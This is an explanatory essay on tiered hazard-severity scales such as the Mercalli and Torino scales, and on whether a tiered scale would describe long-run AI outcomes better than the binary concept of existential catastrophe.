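# Tiered severity scales for hazards, and whether one suits long-run AI outcomes

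## Binary, tiered and continuous ways of describing harm

A tiered severity scale is a small set of ordered, separately defined levels for grading a hazard or the harm it has done. Astronomers use the Torino scale for asteroids that may hit the Earth, and nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale for accidents. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, grades several kinds of climate risk in a similar way. Tiered scales fall between binary concepts and continuous measures. A binary concept sorts outcomes into two classes, such as catastrophe and everything else. A continuous measure, such as energy released or money lost, can take any value in a range.

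People discussing the possible long-run outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use a binary concept, existential catastrophe, which roughly means human extinction or something comparably final. Whether tiers would work better depends on what binary, tiered and continuous descriptions can each do. Earthquakes are a useful first example because people describe them in all three ways.

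### One earthquake, three descriptions

On 28 March 2025 an earthquake struck near Mandalay, Myanmar, and killed more than 5,000 people. The simplest question about any building there is whether the earthquake damaged it. A family deciding whether to sleep indoors may need little more than a yes or no, and sometimes researchers don't either. Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, asked whether living through the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy had made people more impatient about money. They compared households that felt the shaking but escaped damage with households at similar distances from the epicentre that felt none. They excluded anyone whose home was damaged, because the cost of rebuilding would probably have influenced whether those people preferred money now or later. The study didn't need to distinguish a cracked wall from a collapsed house,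 since it excluded both.

A relief agency needs to distinguish cracked walls from collapsed houses. It can use the Modified Mercalli scale, which the American seismologists Harry Wood and Frank Neumann developed in 1931. The scale has twelve levels, written in Roman numerals. In the version reproduced in *Deviance Voronoi Residuals for Space-Time Point Process Models* (2024), only a few people at rest notice level II shaking, mostly on upper floors. At VIII, ordinary substantial buildings suffer considerable damage and some partly collapse. At XII, the damage is total. Shaking along the Myanmar rupture probably exceeded VIII, according to shake maps described in the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Share Early Analyses of Myanmar Earthquake*. A responder who knows the definitions can use such a map to guess which towns have collapsed buildings.

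In *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale*, the United States Geological Survey (USGS) calls the scale's levels an arbitrary ranking with no mathematical basis, though one that means more to a nonscientist than a magnitude does. Construction methods have changed since the scale was developed in 1931. Some of the effects that originally defined levels X and above also turned out to depend less on the strength of the shaking than on whether the ground was prone to spectacular failure, so USGS now gives those criteria less weight. Its page *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?* lists X as the highest value.

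Seismologists who want to compare earthquakes across continents and decades use a continuous measure, moment magnitude. USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity* gives the calculation in two steps:

- seismic moment M₀ = rigidity of the rock × area of fault that slipped × distance it slipped
- moment magnitude M_w = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1), with M₀ in newton-metres

The formula for earthquake magnitude applies even to earthquakes larger than any recorded. Suppose a fault 14,000 km long and 100 km wide slipped 30 metres, in rock with a typical rigidity of 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals. Multiplying these four numbers, in standard units, gives a moment of about 1.26 × 10²⁴, whose logarithm is 24.1. Subtracting 9.1 and taking two thirds of the result gives a magnitude of 10. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the measured wave amplitude and about 32 times the energy. Seismologists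 can also add the energies of separate earthquakes. The USGS estimates that all the earthquakes of the past 110 years or so released as much energy as a single one of magnitude 9.95.

Moment magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, not the harm it causes. Each earthquake has one magnitude but many intensities, because intensity is the strength of the earthquake's effects at a given place and varies with distance, depth and the local ground. The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California (magnitude 6.7) shook a wider area, and more intensely, than the slightly larger Nisqually earthquake in Washington State (6.8), because it started much closer to the surface. Harm also depends on who lives nearby. USGS notes that an earthquake that kills many people in a city may have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife.

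In July 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Kamchatka in the Russian Far East. *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (Yin, Allstadt and colleagues, 2026) ranks it as the sixth largest ever recorded by instruments. It released about forty times as much energy as the Myanmar earthquake, which had a magnitude of 7.7. Yet its highest Mercalli level was IX, compared with X for Myanmar, and the wiki article *2025 Kamchatka earthquake* counts one death, an indirect one. Anyone who designs a severity scale has to decide whether its levels grade the event or its effects, because the two can give opposite rankings.

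### What arithmetic each description allows

The standard warning against treating the numerals on these scales alike just because they look alike comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. He was replying to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had not agreed after seven years on whether human sensation could be measured. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that measurement is just the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on how far its numbers could change without losing information, and a statistic is legitimate if it still holds after those changes. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains this principle with the simple example of length. Inches and centimetres are equally good, so no sound conclusion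 about length should depend on which is used.

| Type of scale | Changes that lose nothing | Statistics it permits | Earthquake example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Counts, most common class | Damaged or undamaged |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | The above, plus median and percentiles | Mercalli level |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The above, plus mean and standard deviation | Moment magnitude |
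| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | The above, plus statements such as "twice as much" | Seismic moment |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Seismic moment has a true zero, when a fault has not slipped, so one moment can be double another. Magnitude is logarithmic and its zero is set by convention, and very small earthquakes have negative magnitudes. A magnitude of 8 is therefore not twice a magnitude of 4, although the step from 4 to 5 multiplies the moment by the same factor as the step from 7 to 8. In the binary case, "damaged" is worse than "undamaged", but with only two classes this order doesn't allow any further calculations.

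Tiered scales are ordinal, which means level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unstated amount. Stevens allowed medians for such scales but warned that means are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Suppose an agency records earthquakes only by whole-number tier, and each tier stands for 32 times the energy of the one below. The north of a country has two earthquakes in tier 6, and the south has one in tier 5 and one in tier 7. Both regions average 6. But if a tier 6 earthquake releases one unit of energy, the north has had two units and the south just over 32 (32 from the larger earthquake and 1/32 from the smaller), about sixteen times as much.

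A ranking based on average Mercalli levels can also reverse when the levels are renumbered, even if their order stays the same. Three towns in a valley record levels II, II and VIII, while three towns on the coast all record III. The valley's mean is 4 and the coast's is 3, so the valley ranks as worse hit. The numerals are arbitrary, so Wood and Neumann could have kept 1 and 2 for the lowest levels and numbered the rest from 7 upwards. III would then be 7 and VIII would be 12. The valley would average 5.3 and the coast 7, so the coast would rank as worse hit although nothing had changed in any town.

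The median ranks the coast above the valley under either numbering. That consistency is not much help, since the coast felt something like a passing truck while buildings in one valley town partly collapsed. For hazards the worst cases usually matter most, and they can have no effect on the median. It seems safer to report the number of towns at each level (one at VIII, two at II), which is valid on any scale.

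Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, and conceded that they often lead to fruitful results. Some statisticians go further and reject his typology. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected that its users had never dealt with the classical criticisms of it and were ignoring decades of progress in data analysis. That complaint is reasonable when software picks a statistical test from the scale type alone, but it is a weaker defence of averaging hazard levels, because one step up may mean thirty times the harm or hardly any more.

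### What a level may express

A level can express how likely an event is, how severe it would be, or what people should do about it. Designers often combine these without saying so. After the Kamchatka earthquake, USGS issued a yellow alert for deaths and a red one for economic losses. The Watchers (2025), a website that tracks natural hazards, relayed the standard explanation of the red alert, which was that extensive damage was probable, the disaster was likely to be widespread, losses might be 0 to 4 per cent of Russia's GDP, and past events at this level had required a national or international response. The colour therefore combined a likelihood, a severity and a hint about the response. An official who reads "red" cannot tell whether USGS was fairly sure of moderate losses or saw a small chance of huge ones, and these might require different preparations.

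A forecast can state the size of a hazard separately from its probability. For Myanmar, USGS's *M 7.7 Mandalay, Burma (Myanmar) Earthquake* gave a 40 per cent chance of further earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more within the first week, and by 2 April had lowered this to 9 per cent. Because the magnitude threshold stayed the same, readers can see that only the probability changed, and can combine the two numbers with what they know about local buildings.

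The colour alerts also differ from Mercalli levels in being forecast ratings, which are levels given to something that may happen. USGS issued a red alert for Myanmar immediately after the shock, before anyone could have counted the dead, so that governments and aid organisations could start to mobilise. A Mercalli level is an outcome rating, given to something that has happened or that the rater supposes to have happened. Seismologists traditionally assign it afterwards, from what people felt and what broke.

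A forecast rating is much harder to prove wrong than an outcome rating, which is wrong if it misdescribes the damage. The British Geological Survey's *Kamchatka* records damage to buildings and several injuries, which looks mild for a red alert, but the estimate of losses started at zero and a probable disaster does not always happen. Judging forecast ratings fairly would require many of them and a record of what followed each, which cannot exist for an event that can happen only once.

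### Existential catastrophe, and the question for tiers

The binary concept that dominates discussion of the worst long-run outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 he wrote of outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", a phrase repeated in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), a fuller treatment, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. "Humanity" includes whatever our descendants become.

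Extinction is only one of the four classes Bostrom distinguished. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is close to the greatest feasible control over nature. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

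Bostrom derived this binary concept from tiered scales. The paper grades the scope of a risk in five steps, from one person to nearly all future generations, and its severity in three: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Existential risks are those in the highest tier of both. Probability is a separate variable.

Drawing one line around that corner gives a simple rule of thumb, which Bostrom called maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. People who disagree about how good various futures would be can still share that aim, and forecasters have only one probability to estimate. But the rule ignores differences among the outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe. In an older thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He held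 that the difference between the two wars is much larger than the difference between peace and the first war. The binary line is consistent with that judgement, but it also puts the war that kills 99 per cent in the same class as peace if the survivors eventually rebuild.

The continuous alternative is to measure the fraction of value lost, which is the share of the best attainable long-run value that an outcome permanently removes, on a stated ethical view. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several definitions, including a similar one that counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition puts a cutoff on a continuous measure but doesn't specify how large the fraction must be.

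A loss can be stated as a fraction of the future's value without a ratio scale, which would need a true zero of value that no one has. An interval scale is enough because Greaves measures the value of the future as a difference, namely what would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. If extinction scores 0, the best attainable future 100 and some outcome 30, the loss is 70 per cent. Doubling every score and adding 50 gives 50, 250 and 110, and the loss is 140 out of 200, still 70 per cent. A future worse than extinction loses more than 100 per cent, so the measure has no natural limit at the bad end. The harder problem is that nobody can observe these scores, and different ethical views would assign very different ones.

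This definition is also hard to apply soon after the event. Greaves imagines a totalitarian takeover, made possible by AI, that looks permanent. Someone judging it shortly afterwards could not be certain it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. Raters therefore usually cannot grade long-run outcomes by looking at the damage, as with the Mercalli scale. They can instead suppose that the regime lasts, grade that outcome, and state separately how likely it is.

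A few ordered tiers might keep some of the information in a continuous measure while staying as clear as the binary concept, so that people with different values could still classify an outcome and agree on what they mean without sharing numbers. For advanced AI, the tiers would distinguish between outcomes that all count as "existential catastrophe", and between some that don't. Whether such a scale would work depends partly on how likely in-between outcomes are, since some philosophers suspect that the long-run future will have either nearly all of its possible value or almost none.

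## Deciding whether long-run outcomes call for tiers

Bostrom accepted in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thought it "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices" when many roughly equally plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, quote this remark and argue that likely futures probably do not fall into two such groups.

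Whether long-run outcomes call for tiers depends on how probability is distributed across them. A binary concept loses very little information if nearly all the probability lies in two narrow clusters of outcomes. If outcomes are more spread out, the class "no existential catastrophe" could include both a future with 40 per cent of the best attainable value and one with 95 per cent.

A popular story about AI sorts long-run outcomes into two clusters. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, an essay that rejects this forecast, summarises the version common on the forum LessWrong. In that version, someone builds an incredibly powerful AI fairly soon. The result is more or less utopia if people have solved the alignment problem (roughly, how to make an AI pursue the goals they intend) and applied the solution, and otherwise everyone dies.

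### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi call the two-cluster view Dichotomy. Under this view, when we consider the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe, much of the probability lies at low or near-zero value, much at some high value, and little in between. This also has to hold whatever people do, because if some action could push the future into the gap, people choosing between actions would need to know about the outcomes there.

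A binary concept needs a little more than Dichotomy. People must be able to change the odds of ending up in each cluster, and each cluster must be narrow compared with the distance between them. The less people can shift those odds, the narrower the clusters must be. Suppose the best available policy cuts the chance of the bad cluster by one percentage point, and the good cluster runs from 90 to 100 per cent of the best attainable value. Moving the future from the bottom of the good cluster to the top could then be worth several times as much as the policy.

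### Whether surviving civilisations would converge

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. As they read him, a civilisation good enough to reach 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to reach something like 90 per cent.

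Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Without rivals, the dictator would also face no competitive pressure, so the value of the resulting society could be almost anything. Futures without a dictator could also miss the best path. People might never work out what is valuable, might put their own interests first, or might be constrained by earlier decisions.

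Convergence looks more plausible if people become extremely rich. The idea is that extra wealth soon does little for its owner, while someone who wants to do good can always use more. Suppose a person's utility is ln x + y/1,000,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. One more unit spent on themselves adds about 1/x, and one more spent on moral causes adds 1/1,000,000, so they stop spending on themselves at x = 1,000,000. With a trillion units to spend, they would give all but a millionth of them to moral causes, even though they care about morality very weakly.

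MacAskill and Assadi object that a desire can be insatiable without being good. Some people may want to collect cosmic resources just to have them. Many may want to be the richest person alive, which only one of them can be, however much wealth there is. Others may spend everything on a mistaken moral cause, such as building endless temples to their god. A defender of convergence could answer that people who want to do whatever is right, and aren't attached to one cause, will share evidence and gradually come to agree. That seems reasonable, but their agreement would bring the future close to the best only if they controlled most of the resources and their shared view was correct.

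### Whether value has a ceiling

Dichotomy would also hold if a near-best future were easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with very little suffering. It seems wrong to give up that world for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better one and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. One explanation is that value has an upper limit and the common-sense utopia is close to it.

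The tanh function, which rises steeply and then levels off, is a simple model of how value depends on total wellbeing. If a fairly good world has one unit of wellbeing, its value is tanh(1), or 76 per cent of the ceiling. Two units give 96 per cent, three give 99.5 per cent, and a million would add less than half a percentage point more. Most civilisations that survived and grew would therefore have nearly the same value, close to the ceiling.

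This only works if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that the present world isn't already there. A ceiling on the total also makes the value of helping someone today depend on how well things went in ancient societies or on distant planets, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd.

For a severity scale, the more important problem concerns the worst outcomes. Extra happiness may add less and less value, but a future with ten times as many people in extreme suffering seems about ten times as bad. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the worst futures could vary continuously over a very long range below zero, and the binary concept would put painless extinction in the same class as all of them.

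### Whether only the best uses of resources matter

MacAskill and Assadi's "extremity of the best" is the idea that the best use of a given amount of matter and energy produces far more value than almost any other likely use. They call the hypothetical best product valorium. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation would have nearly all the attainable value if it made valorium everywhere, and almost none if it made anything else. In their precise version, the other positive-value uses are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the best ones.

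An argument for this has to consider the things that future people are likely to make, rather than all possible arrangements of matter. Almost all possible arrangements are worthless, but that doesn't show that people are unlikely to make valuable ones. Almost none of them are cars either, yet companies make cars because people want them.

Evidence from human experience is mixed on how extreme the differences between experiences can be. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the sensation of light, sound or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests less extreme differences. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience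 followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the first option seems to doubt that the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as the best they have had.

The choice of the ten years might just reflect a lack of imagination. Evolution didn't optimise humans for wellbeing, so the highest wellbeing humans reach may be a poor guide to what is possible. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about how extreme the best outcomes are.

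A better argument for two clusters doesn't depend on human experience. With mature technology, the most efficient way to produce one thing probably yields very little of anything else, as a chip factory yields no food. A civilisation that did not deliberately aim at value would therefore produce hardly any by accident. The wide range of possible values also makes middling futures unlikely. Suppose the value of the future could fall anywhere across 40 orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. Only the top two lie between 1 and 100 per cent of the maximum, so the future would have a 95 per cent chance of being worth less than 1 per cent of the maximum, which would look like zero on an ordinary graph. Someone who expects middling futures has to explain what would bring a civilisation so near the maximum and then stop it from getting there.

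### Divided resources and uncertain forecasts

A division of resources could produce middling futures. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If the groups that make valorium hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future has about 30 per cent of the best attainable value, even if everything the other groups make is worthless. That share could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, and people might be able to change it slightly, for instance by giving better moral views more representation when space settlement begins. This seems to be the strongest argument against Dichotomy because it holds even if extremity of the best is true.

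The case for tiers is weaker if there are very many groups and they act independently. Suppose the groups have equal shares of resources, and each has a 20 per cent chance of using its share well. With ten groups, the fraction of resources used well has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so outcomes vary a lot. With ten thousand groups, the standard deviation is 0.4 points, and practically every surviving civilisation gets about 20 per cent of the best attainable value. Avoiding extinction might then matter more than anything else. But groups that all come from one planet are unlikely to be independent. A mistake made before they separated could affect most of them, which would make outcomes vary more.

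MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument rests on uncertainty about whether civilisations converge, whether value has a ceiling and how good the best uses of resources are. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses. In one, half of futures have no value and half have the maximum. In the other, futures are spread evenly between those extremes. The combined forecast puts a quarter of the probability at each end and half in between, so it is not dichotomous.

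They acknowledge that this averaging is too quick if more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. If the best futures were worth a thousand times more under extremity of the best than under other views, its two clusters would dominate the calculation. They reply that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories. It is also hard to say where this reasoning should stop. Someone who gives extra weight to a thousandfold difference should give even more to a hundred-thousandfold difference, unless they are at least a hundred times less confident in it. It seems odd to be that sure about something so poorly understood.

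A more practical reason for a scale to allow for middling outcomes is that its users won't know which hypothesis is true either, and many will give those outcomes some probability.

### A weaker version, and whether anything lasts

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt complains that MacAskill and Assadi attack a form of Dichotomy that was fairly implausible to start with. He has more sympathy for a weaker claim about lock-in, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. He suggests that most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. He admits exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but thinks the claim could still guide many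 decisions.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, a binary concept is a sensible default, and tiers would mainly help with the exceptions. Nobody knows how common those exceptions are, but divided control of space does not look especially unlikely, since many parties might want a share.

Another defence of the binary concept is that only extinction has permanent effects. Dictatorships and world wars would matter enormously to the people who lived through them, but their effects would fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would justify focusing only on extinction, which is a narrower category than existential catastrophe. They also think the claim is probably false, and consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by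 copying itself exactly and checking its goals against stored backups. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first division of space could last.

Lock-in can also start from temporary power. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use them to gain another twenty, and develop AGI within that time.

### What a binary concept can cost

MacAskill and Assadi offer a formula for what people overlook if they attend only to existential catastrophe. Let Pₓ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and let Kₓ be the expected value of the future if they take it and no such catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, the impact of the action is:

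(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

They apply the distinction to a case called Strong World Government. Terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this happens within the century. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. Taking K_b as 1:

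- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- total = −0.04

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours the world government anyway. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper by its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". With the same 5 per cent loss, the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk above 5 per cent.

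A hypothetical exception doesn't refute a rule of thumb. But MacAskill and Assadi test the stricter principle that, in the decisions with the highest long-run stakes, any action with nearly the best overall impact (say 90 per cent of the maximum) must also have close to the best existential impact (say 88 per cent). Cotton-Barratt doubts he would have accepted this principle even when he broadly accepted maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance on finding better actions, not only an argument that some exist. That is a fair point about how to choose priorities, but it does less to defend the binary concept as a description, since someone who uses it to describe the world government leaves out the entire loss.

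Tiers might not capture that loss either. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) calls a future "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50 per cent. If the future without the world government scored 100, the one with it would score 95, and both would be near-best. A designer could add a cutoff at 97, but it is hard to imagine anyone estimating the value of the long-run future that precisely.

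The formula is also partly binary. It assigns zero value to every existential catastrophe, so replacing permanent, extreme suffering with painless extinction would count as no improvement.

### Where a drastic loss begins

Bostrom's definition includes only permanent losses of potential that are "drastic", and Greaves considers how large a loss that should be. In her formal definitions, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than some fraction α of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. She suggests 90 per cent for α but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She thinks that no cutoff is principled and that a vague one is desirable because the concept itself is vague.

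How much this vagueness matters depends on how losses are distributed. If Dichotomy is true, a cutoff anywhere in the gap gives the same probability of catastrophe. If losses are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the probability is 50 per cent with a cutoff at 50 and only 10 per cent with a cutoff at 90. Two forecasters using these cutoffs could then agree on the probability of every outcome and still report risks that differ by a factor of five. A designer can check how much the cutoff matters by asking forecasters for the probability of losses above 50, 70 and 90 per cent. If their answers hardly change, a single cutoff is probably good enough.

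Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe by a loss of expected value. Under that definition, a global dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown counts as an existential catastrophe from the day it takes over, even if it later falls. Because a loss of expected value is a change in the forecast, a designer who wants to grade outcomes needs a definition based on how things actually turn out.

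The designer also has to decide whether losses must be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but she thinks it may be useful to exclude such cases to focus on more realistic ones.

MacAskill and Assadi propose their own threshold for the "grand challenges" they want people who care about the long-run future to work on. An event counts as a grand challenge if the decisions people make around it change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 per cent. An event would just qualify if those decisions had a 1 per cent chance of changing the future's value by a tenth.

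This threshold applies to decisions and doesn't measure how bad an outcome is. The decision whether to form the world government is about forty times the threshold, although the government reduces the future's value by only 5 per cent. A permanent dictatorship that no decision could prevent or soften would not qualify, however terrible it was.

### Matching the description to the distribution

| How outcomes are distributed | Binary concept | Tiered scale | Continuous measure |
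|---|---|---|---|
| Two narrow clusters | Loses almost nothing | Has levels that are nearly always empty | Adds detail of little use |
| Several separate clusters | Merges clusters that differ greatly | Can give each cluster a level, with cutoffs in the gaps | Adds little to the tiers |
| A smooth spread | Gives results that depend heavily on the cutoff | Narrows the range, but with arbitrary cutoffs | Loses nothing, if anyone can estimate it |
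| A long tail worse than extinction | Treats extinction and hell alike | Can separate them, but the worst level has no end | Keeps the differences, without a natural limit |

Tiers have the clearest advantage where outcomes fall into several clusters. Lock-in might produce such clusters if only a few kinds of society were stable. MacAskill and Assadi ask why anyone should expect only one end state even if there is some convergence, and several end states would suit a tiered scale. But they don't argue that the number would be small, and a dictator could choose almost any kind of society.

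Forethought gives a reason to expect a smoother distribution. It treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, which might include the size of the population, how people treat digital minds and whether they understand wellbeing correctly. One serious flaw can then ruin a future that is excellent in other ways. With five factors, a civilisation that scores 80 per cent on each gets 33 per cent of the best attainable value, and one that scores 50 per cent on each gets 3 per cent. Outcomes would be concentrated near the bottom of the range and become rarer towards the top, without an obvious gap for a cutoff.

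A continuous measure would in theory suit that distribution best, but raters could hardly tell a future worth 30 per cent from one worth 35, and might disagree about whether either was better than extinction. A few broad tiers may be as much detail as they can use, even if the cutoffs are arbitrary.

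## Grading a possible future event: the Torino asteroid scale

The Torino scale has eleven levels, from 0 to 10, that astronomers use to tell the public how much attention an asteroid deserves if it might hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Each level combines how likely a collision is with how much damage it would do. Anyone who designs tiers for long-run AI outcomes has to decide whether to combine the two as well, and astronomers have more than 25 years of experience with a scale that does.

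### From two numbers to one level

Astronomers work out a Torino level from p, the probability of a collision, and E, the energy it would release in megatons of TNT. They calculate p from the asteroid's orbit. E depends on the asteroid's speed, which they know well, and its mass, which they usually have to estimate from its brightness. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues thought this gave the mass to within a factor of about two in most cases (*Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, 2002).

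The energy cutoffs are 1, 100 and 100,000 megatons, which roughly separate negligible, local, regional and global damage. The probability cutoffs are 1 and 99 per cent. The other boundaries are three lines, which run diagonally across a chart with logarithmic axes:

- lower line: p = 0.00215 × E^(−2/3)
- middle line: p = 0.215 × E^(−2/3)
- upper line: p = 21.5 × E^(−2/3)

The last column of this table shortens the current official wording from CNEOS, NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies.

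| Level | Colour | Probability and energy | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Below the lower line, or under 1 megaton | No hazard |
| 1 | Green | Between the lower and middle lines, under 1% | Routine discovery, no cause for public concern |
| 2 | Yellow | Between the middle and upper lines, under 1% | Merits astronomers' attention, collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | 1–99%, 1–100 megatons | Possible local destruction |
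| 4 | Yellow | At least 1% and 100 megatons, below the upper line | Possible regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | Above the upper line, under 99% and 100,000 megatons | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | Above the upper line, under 1% | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | 1–99%, at least 100,000 megatons | Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
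| 8 | Red | At least 99%, 1–100 megatons | Certain collision, local destruction |
| 9 | Red | At least 99%, 100–100,000 megatons | Certain collision, regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | At least 99%, at least 100,000 megatons | Certain collision, global catastrophe |

Along the diagonal lines, higher energy offsets lower probability. A one-megaton asteroid reaches level 1 at a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and a thousand-megaton asteroid at about 0.002 per cent, so a thousand times the energy offsets a hundredfold drop in probability. If the lines followed expected energy (probability multiplied by energy), it would offset a thousandfold drop. Chesley and colleagues complain that the scale understates very large impacts for this reason, and makes small ones look more worrying than the threat alone would justify.

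The slope makes more sense if a level is partly a measure of how unusual an event is. Big asteroids hit the Earth much less often than small ones, so a given probability of being hit by a big one is more unusual. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), in which the scale's creator Richard Binzel set out the adopted version, ties level 1 to probabilities comparable to the annual chance of a random impact of the same size. It also acknowledges that a problem with several dimensions can't be perfectly reduced to one.

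Levels 8 to 10, the red levels, apply only to collisions that are practically certain, so they rank severity by energy alone. An asteroid that later observations might rule out can get no higher than 7, which keeps false alarms out of the red levels. But this rule also means that a higher level isn't always worse. A certain impact of two megatons is level 8, yet almost anyone would prefer it to a 98 per cent chance of a million-megaton impact, which is level 7.

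### A scale that frightened people

Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began thinking about a rating system in the early 1990s. Rayl (2005) recounts in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* that Binzel described it to the astronomer Carl Sagan at a dinner in 1992 and presented it to a United Nations conference in 1995. Binzel called it a hazard index, and few people took it up.

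Two false alarms made the need for a scale clearer. In March 1998 the New York Post covered the asteroid 1997 XF11 under the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye", which MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters* cites as the kind of coverage Binzel hoped to prevent. Archival images later helped astronomers rule out an impact. Astronomers then announced that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, might hit the Earth, but quickly withdrew the prediction. The European Space Agency (ESA) called this a further embarrassment. In June 1999 Binzel took a reworked index to a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian). The participants adopted it, and the International Astronomical Union endorsed it the following month.

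Critics soon complained that the scale was scaring people, which Binzel admitted was the opposite of what he had intended. The problem was mostly the wording. Level 1 originally covered "events meriting careful monitoring". To astronomers this meant that someone should keep tracking the object, but Binzel told Rayl that ordinary readers took it to mean "uh-oh, astronomers are worried". The heading for Levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern", didn't specify who should be concerned.

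Some astronomers thought it better to say nothing until they had more data. The International Astronomical Union's working group decided instead to publish what they knew after a few days of checking. That made the wording more important, because the public would hear about many asteroids that later turned out to be harmless.

Binzel and dozens of colleagues rewrote the descriptions and announced the new version in April 2005. Binzel said in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* that the calculations were "exactly the same". Level 1 became "normal", and levels 2 to 4 now merited "attention by astronomers". The group also added to the descriptions of levels 1 to 4 that new observations would probably move the asteroid to level 0. Binzel had followed the criticism of the American government's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which gave people no guidance on what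 to do or when to worry, so he tried to specify who should pay attention and when. At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away.

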